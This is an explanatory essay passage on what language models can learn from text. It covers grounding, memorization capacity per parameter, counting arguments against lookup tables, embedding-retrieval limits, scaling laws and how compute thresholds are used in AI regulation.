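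In a 2025 follow-up, Vafa and colleagues found signs that Othello networks tend to group boards by which moves are legal next rather than by where every disc is. That grouping would be enough to predict moves. The finding also fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that a model's internal states might track real features of the world without dividing it up as people do.

### Smell, touch and movement

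If text contains information about the world, it should convey some kinds better than others. Qihui Xu and colleagues tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025). They asked models from OpenAI and Google to rate 4,442 words on scales that people had already used, such as how pleasant a thing is, how strongly people experience it by smell, and how much they use their hands or feet with it.

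The models agreed well with people on features that don't involve the senses or movement, such as emotional tone. Agreement was lower for sensory features and lowest for motor ones. Models whose training included images were closer to people on visual features. This is roughly what we would expect if meaning has several parts and text conveys some better than others.

The title overstates the results, because lower agreement doesn't mean that text conveys nothing about smell or movement. The models with and without image training also differed in other ways, including size. A model could rate "rose" correctly for smell from what people have written about roses. The experiment compares knowledge about sensory experience and doesn't test whether the model has such experience or could recognize a rose.

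### An object on a pushed table

LeCun has made a more specific claim about what text leaves out. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that anyone knows an object on a table will move if you push the table, but he believed that no text explains this. He concluded that a model trained on text would never learn it, even one as powerful as an imagined "GPT-5000".

After ChatGPT's release later that year, people asked it the question and got the right answer. This isn't a perfect test, because discussion of the interview could have entered the training data of later models. But even if LeCun was right that nobody had written the explanation down, his conclusion didn't follow, because a text can convey a fact without explaining it. If a character wheels a tea trolley into a room and pours the tea, the teapot must have moved with the trolley. Thousands of such stories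 make sense only if objects usually move with whatever carries them.

His other argument compares amounts of data. In the 2024 lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, he estimated that a large model trains on 10¹³ tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumed that the optic nerves have two million fibres which each carry ten bytes per second:

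$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

That is more than 50 times as much as the model's text, but the ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. In later talks, LeCun assumed one byte per second per fibre and a larger amount of text, which makes the two totals about equal, at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes.

Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child sees nearly the same thing from one moment to the next. If 99% of the visual data in the first calculation were predictable from the rest, the remaining 1.15 × 10¹³ bytes would be fewer than the bytes of text. Text is redundant too, but people have already selected and summarized what they put into it.

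LeCun accepts that vision is highly redundant and regards this as an advantage, because a system that learns by prediction needs regularities to discover. This is a good point, since nothing can be learned by predicting random noise. But if redundancy matters, the number of bytes alone is not enough to support the argument. Children born blind receive almost none of this visual data, yet they still learn to talk and to reason about objects. Their case is evidence against the importance of the amount of visual data. It doesn't count against LeCun's broader view that learning from text is too narrow, because these children also have touch, hearing and movement.

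### Images, robots and tools

Line 2 of Bender and Koller's argument is false of many current models, which train on images as well as text. The premise of LeCun's argument about the table is also false of a model trained on video, because video can show the object moving. But if the original worry was that models lack direct contact with the world, adding images may not remove it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière show why with an imaginary implant that records everything a person perceives and does. A model trained on the lifetime recordings of millions of people could learn to predict the next few seconds of experience, and it would learn in great detail how words go with sights, sounds and movements. But it would still have received only recordings, just as a language model receives only text. Anyone who thinks a language model's data cut it off from the world therefore has to explain why these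 recordings wouldn't do the same, or accept that the difference is one of degree.

They argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, because reference depends on why training strengthened a given internal state. On this account, a language model that merely passes commands to a separate robot controller is no closer to referring to things. Newer robot systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, however, learn from images, language, the robot's joint positions and its actions together, so training can favour internal states because they help the robot do its task.

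Search results and error messages depend on how things are now, so tools weaken both Bender and Koller's argument and Shanahan's argument about belief. If the developers also train the model on whether its use of tools succeeds, its training no longer consists only of predicting text or pleasing people. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether the resulting representations belong to the language model or to the larger system that includes its tools.

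## What do the number of parameters and the amount of training computation show?

A language model's parameters take up a fixed amount of computer memory, so they can hold only so much text. Researchers can measure this storage, which lets them test part of the claim that a model only stitches together stored text. If a model reliably does something that would take far more stored text than its parameters can hold, it is not just retrieving answers.

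### How much a parameter stores

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Developers often store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which can hold at most 16 bits of information. In practice, training stores much less in each parameter.

To measure how much information a model stores, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote biographies of imaginary people. They gave each person a random name, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and stated these facts in sentences. Because they had chosen the facts at random, they could calculate how much information the sentences contained. For example, a birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities contains about 16 bits, and the facts about one person contain about 48 bits, not counting the name. They trained models from scratch on the sentences and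 used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size or shape, if they saw each fact about 1,000 times. At that rate, the facts about a million such people would fit into just under 30 million parameters. The models could use the facts to answer questions, so they had not merely memorized sentences. But when seven-eighths of the training text was junk and the models saw each useful fact 100 times, their capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. It fell by only a factor of 2 when every useful passage began with the same special token, as if every Wikipedia article began with the site's name.

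Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction on the training data had to come from memory. They measured

$$\text{memorized bits} = H(X) - H(X \mid \hat\theta)$$

where H(X) is the number of bits needed to write down the dataset and the other term is the number still needed by someone who has the trained model. They enlarged the dataset until the difference stopped growing.

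| Experiment | Conditions | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Each fact seen about 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Each fact seen about 100 times | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Parameters rounded to 4 bits after training | 0.7 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 16-bit parameters | 3.5 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 32-bit parameters | 3.8 |

These figures don't really conflict, since storing facts in a usable form is a different task from storing raw tokens. But they depend on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' method to another family of small transformers and measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter. It also points out that such results measure what training achieved, so they are not upper limits on how much a model can store.

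Extrapolations to everything people know are much rougher. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters.

### Block's machine and the addition table

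In 1981, Ned Block imagined a lookup machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone might say to it, so it would talk exactly like an intelligent person. According to Millière and Buckner, most philosophers agree that such a machine would not be intelligent. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

The example only has to be possible in principle. Nobody could build the machine, because the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those texts are gibberish, but there are far too many sensible ones to list. So if we know a real system's size, we can sometimes use its behaviour to rule out that it is a lookup table.

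Addition is the clearest case. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of 10-digit numbers, and each sum takes about 34 bits to write down:

$$10^{20} \times 34\ \text{bits} \approx 3\times 10^{21}\ \text{bits}$$

A trillion parameters hold about 2 × 10¹² bits at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate and 3.6 × 10¹² at Morris and colleagues'. The table is therefore about a billion times too big, so a model that filled all its memory with sums could store the answers for only about one pair in a billion. Even if every parameter held its full 16 bits, the table would still be nearly 200 million times too big.

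Current models get random sums of this length right almost every time, so they can't be reading the answers from a stored table. This assumes that they work without a calculator and that the pairs really are random, since people write down some sums far more often than others. The training text is also too small to supply such a table. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is less than one token for every six million pairs.

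The counting argument shows very little about which method the model uses. The table needs 3 × 10²¹ bits only if every entry is stored separately. A schoolchild can do the same additions with 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying, and many other methods would also fit in a model's memory. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that one pathway estimates the rough size of 36 + 59 while another works out the last digit, partly from a memorized table of digit pairs. The counting argument rules out retrieving whole answers, but not parts of them. It also doesn't show that a method that works for ten-digit numbers will work for hundred-digit numbers.

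It also doesn't apply to tests that a model could memorize. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that neural networks can learn random labels for millions of examples, where there is no pattern to find. A model could therefore get a perfect score on a few thousand published questions by memorizing the answers.

### Too many combinations of skills

Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal made a similar argument about writing in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). They treat each piece of text as drawing on a few randomly chosen skills, such as using a metaphor or reasoning about everyday physics. They show that, under certain assumptions about how a model's loss reflects failures at these skills, larger models should be able to combine more skills at once. The number of combinations grows so quickly as skills are added that a model could not have seen most of them in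 training.

They and several colleagues tested this in *Skill-Mix* (2023). They picked skills at random from a list of about 100, picked a topic, and asked a model for a few sentences that used all the skills. One task was to use a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics in a short text about duelling. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, while most other models of the time failed at two or three. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-4 had gone beyond "stochastic parrot" behaviour.

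Counting combinations is less decisive here than for addition. There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills from 101, or 7.9 billion with 100 topics, and a web-sized corpus may contain more passages than that. The argument therefore also depends on the skills and topics being uncommon. Suppose each skill appears in one passage in 100 and the topic in one in 10,000, all independently. Then a particular combination appears in one passage in 10¹⁴, and a corpus of 100 billion passages almost certainly doesn't contain it. The chance that it does is higher if people often use some of the skills together.

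GPT-4's texts are good evidence that the model doesn't copy whole passages. They show much less about whether it understands a syllogism, because it could be blending stored examples of each skill. Language models also did most of the grading, which is another weakness.

### Tokens that can never come first

Models also have a limited width, meaning the number of values in their internal vectors. At the output, a model has to score perhaps 50,000 tokens using a final vector of only a few thousand numbers. It does this by storing one weight vector w for each token and computing the score w · x, where x is the final vector. (Some models then add a constant for each token.)

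This can make it impossible for a token to get the highest score. Suppose that the weight vectors have only two numbers, so that each token is a point on a sheet of paper, and that token D lies inside the triangle formed by A, B and C. Then D's weight vector is a weighted average of the other three, and so is its score, whatever x is:

$$w_D\cdot x = a\,(w_A\cdot x) + b\,(w_B\cdot x) + c\,(w_C\cdot x), \qquad a+b+c=1$$

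An average with positive weights can't be higher than the highest number in it, so D never has the highest score. Software that always picks the most likely token would never output D, even if D were the right answer, and improving the earlier layers couldn't change that.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, checked 150 public models for tokens that can never be the model's top prediction, whatever the input. They found none in the seven language models. Thirteen of the 143 translation models had some, but these tokens were rare and mostly meaningless fragments. Grivas and colleagues conclude that most people who use these models needn't worry about them.

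Geometry explains much of this. In two dimensions, most points in a large random cloud lie inside a triangle formed by other points, but in a thousand dimensions nearly every point is on the outside unless the cloud is astronomically large. Training also helps, because the optimizer adjusts the weights to raise a token's score whenever that token appears in the text, though very rare tokens get little of this correction. The theorem is correct, but it applies only to an arrangement of weights that wide models hardly ever have.

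### Searching with one vector per document

Width seemed to matter much more for search. Many search systems use a language model to turn each document into a single vector, called an embedding. They turn each query into a vector too and return the k documents whose vectors match it best.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit for this design. Suppose that for every set of k documents out of n, some query must return exactly that set, with each wanted document scoring at least 2γ higher than every unwanted one. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

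$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

The left side is the number of possible sets. Queries with different correct sets must have vectors at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around those vectors don't overlap. These balls must all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, and the right side is the largest number of them that its volume allows.

Weller and colleagues then built a seemingly easy test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short profiles of people, such as one stating that Jon likes quokkas and apples, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes quokkas?" Each question has two right answers. The best embedding models found at most about 20% of the right profiles in their top 100 results, whereas an old-fashioned keyword search found almost all of them.

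The proven limit doesn't explain why the tested models failed. With k = 2, n = 50,000 and γ = 0.1, the inequality requires only 9 dimensions, and the models had between 1,024 and 4,096. Weller and colleagues also found that a version with only the 46 relevant profiles fits into 12 dimensions when an optimizer sets the vectors directly, but the models failed that version too.

Later papers made the mismatch clearer. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that 5 dimensions are enough for LIMIT. *R^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves that about 2k dimensions are enough for any number of documents. These solutions can be useless in practice, though, because the wanted documents may outscore the others by only a tiny margin. For 50,000 documents and k = 2,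 the margin that one such construction guarantees is less than 10⁻²⁰, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to detect reliably. More usefully, *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of dimensions needed for nearly the best possible margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents.

Models fail, then, mostly because they don't learn to produce good query vectors. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, took the document vectors that existing models produce for 20 datasets and calculated a good vector for each query directly. On nearly every dataset, the calculated vectors found at least 95% of the right documents, while the trained models' own query vectors rarely found more than half. After further training on LIMIT questions, one large model answered all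 the training questions perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right profiles for new questions, although all of those profiles had appeared in training.

It is still unclear how much further training helps. S and colleagues found that it raised the share of right profiles in the top ten from about 1% to 40%, but Weller and colleagues found that it raised the share to no more than 2.8%. The model's design also makes a large difference. In Wikum and colleagues' test, a model that keeps a separate vector for each token found 99.8% of the right profiles, perhaps because it can match words in the query directly with words in the document.

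Wikum and colleagues also prove a theorem in which parity again makes a task hard to learn. They construct a search task that a small network could do perfectly, where each document's code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. A learner given only averages over the training data would need exponentially many averages to do better than chance. They acknowledge that the task is contrived, and a learner with access to individual examples can solve it easily with school algebra.

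The limit on width may still matter for searches that must return large sets. For k = 100 and a million documents, Weller and colleagues calculate a minimum of 425 dimensions, again with a margin of γ = 0.1. But Bangachev and colleagues' results imply that this margin is unattainable in any number of dimensions, because when k is small compared with n, the margin can't be much more than 1/(2√k), which is 0.05 for k = 100.

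These limits don't apply to a language model that reads the documents itself. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 relevant profiles and all 1,000 questions at once, it answered every question correctly.

### Does a bigger model do more?

Size does predict a model's average loss well. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs:

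$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a larger model and more text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, for a predicted loss of 1.99. DeepMind's Chinchilla used about the same computation with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, for a predicted loss of 1.94. Chinchilla also scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 67.5% to Gopher's 60%.

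A predictable loss doesn't make each ability predictable. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that some apparently sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. If errors are independent, a model whose accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 90% to 99% goes from 0.1% to 35% to 90% on whole ten-digit answers. In such cases, a forecaster could have predicted the improvement by measuring accuracy on single digits. But the loss formula doesn't specify the right measurement for each task, so somebody has to choose it.

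The number of parameters needed for a given score has also fallen quickly. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU in 2022 was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. In 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion. Better data, including text generated by larger models, explains part of this drop, and training aimed at exam-like questions may also have contributed.

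But Phi-3-mini didn't match larger models at everything. Microsoft's report says it lacks the capacity to store much factual knowledge, and cites its low score on a trivia test. The storage experiments would suggest this result. A method for solving equations may take little room, while a million unrelated birthdays take a million times as much room as one. Size is therefore a better guide to how many facts a model can recall than to how well it reasons. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses this link to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models from the facts they know.

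Training computation is also an imperfect guide to capability. Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably needed less computation than GPT-4.5, though the estimate is uncertain because OpenAI does not publish the figures. GPT-5 was still the stronger model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with reasoning scored 85.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4.5. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI got more improvement per dollar from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from a larger pre-training run, though Epoch did not expect this to last.

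The number of parameters is ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small feedforward networks, called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested such models with 32 experts. The models used only 8.8% of their parameters for any one token, but ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much information per parameter. The total number of parameters is therefore the better guide to how much a model can store, while the number in use determines the computation per token.

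DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 has fewer parameters, 405 billion, but uses all of them for every token, and training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. In DeepSeek's own comparison, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks, with less than a tenth of the training computation.

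### Counting synapses

People sometimes compare parameters with synapses, the connections between neurons. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop neural networks, told MIT Technology Review in May 2023 that the brain has 100 trillion connections and that large language models have a trillion at most. He said that GPT-4 still knows hundreds of times more than any one person, so it may have a much better learning algorithm than people do. Others use the same numbers to argue that a model with so few connections can't match a brain.

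Both arguments treat a synapse and a parameter as similar units. The two may store similar amounts of information. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that each synapse in part of a rat's brain could store about 4.7 bits, based on the range of synapse sizes there. But the number of synapses is a poor guide to how much a person knows. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 from memory experiments that people retain about a billion bits over a lifetime. At 2 bits per parameter, that would fit into a model with 500 million parameters. If both estimates are roughly right, memories of this kind take up a tiny fraction of what the brain's synapses could hold. The rest may serve sight, movement and much else, or store the same things many times over.

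Hinton's conclusion about learning also depends on whether one counts facts stored per connection or learning per word. GPT-4 probably stores more facts per connection than a person does. But it learned from trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps 100 million by adolescence, so people learn far more from each word. Neither measure shows that one learning algorithm is better overall. The argument that models have too few connections is weaker still, because nobody knows how many parameters a given human ability would require.

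### Computation thresholds in law

Lawmakers use training computation despite these problems. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Based on the figures above, Llama 3.1 exceeds that threshold but DeepSeek-V3 does not.

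A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that a model over the threshold poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and the number of users. Under the Act, computation is therefore evidence about ability that other evidence can outweigh.

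American state laws rely more heavily on the amount of training computation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same computation threshold.

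In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for rules based on training computation. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, an outsider can check it fairly easily, and models trained with more of it are more capable on average. A threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford such large training runs. They recommend thresholds only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination, not to decide which safeguards a model needs.

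Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a computation threshold to identify risky models reliably. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for four years, performance that once took 10²⁵ operations to reach would take about 1.6 × 10²³. A threshold on training computation also misses abilities that come from longer reasoning at the time of use, or from training a small model on a large model's answers. The same amount of computation can also be more worrying in some fields than in others. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations for most models but at 10²³ for models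 trained mainly on biological sequences.

These objections count strongly against using a threshold to declare a model safe, but much less against using one to decide which models to examine first, since the largest training runs still tend to produce some of the most capable models. Regulators do need a way to include models that the threshold misses. The European Commission can designate smaller models, but California's definition has no equivalent provision. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definition, and the legislature would have to adopt them.
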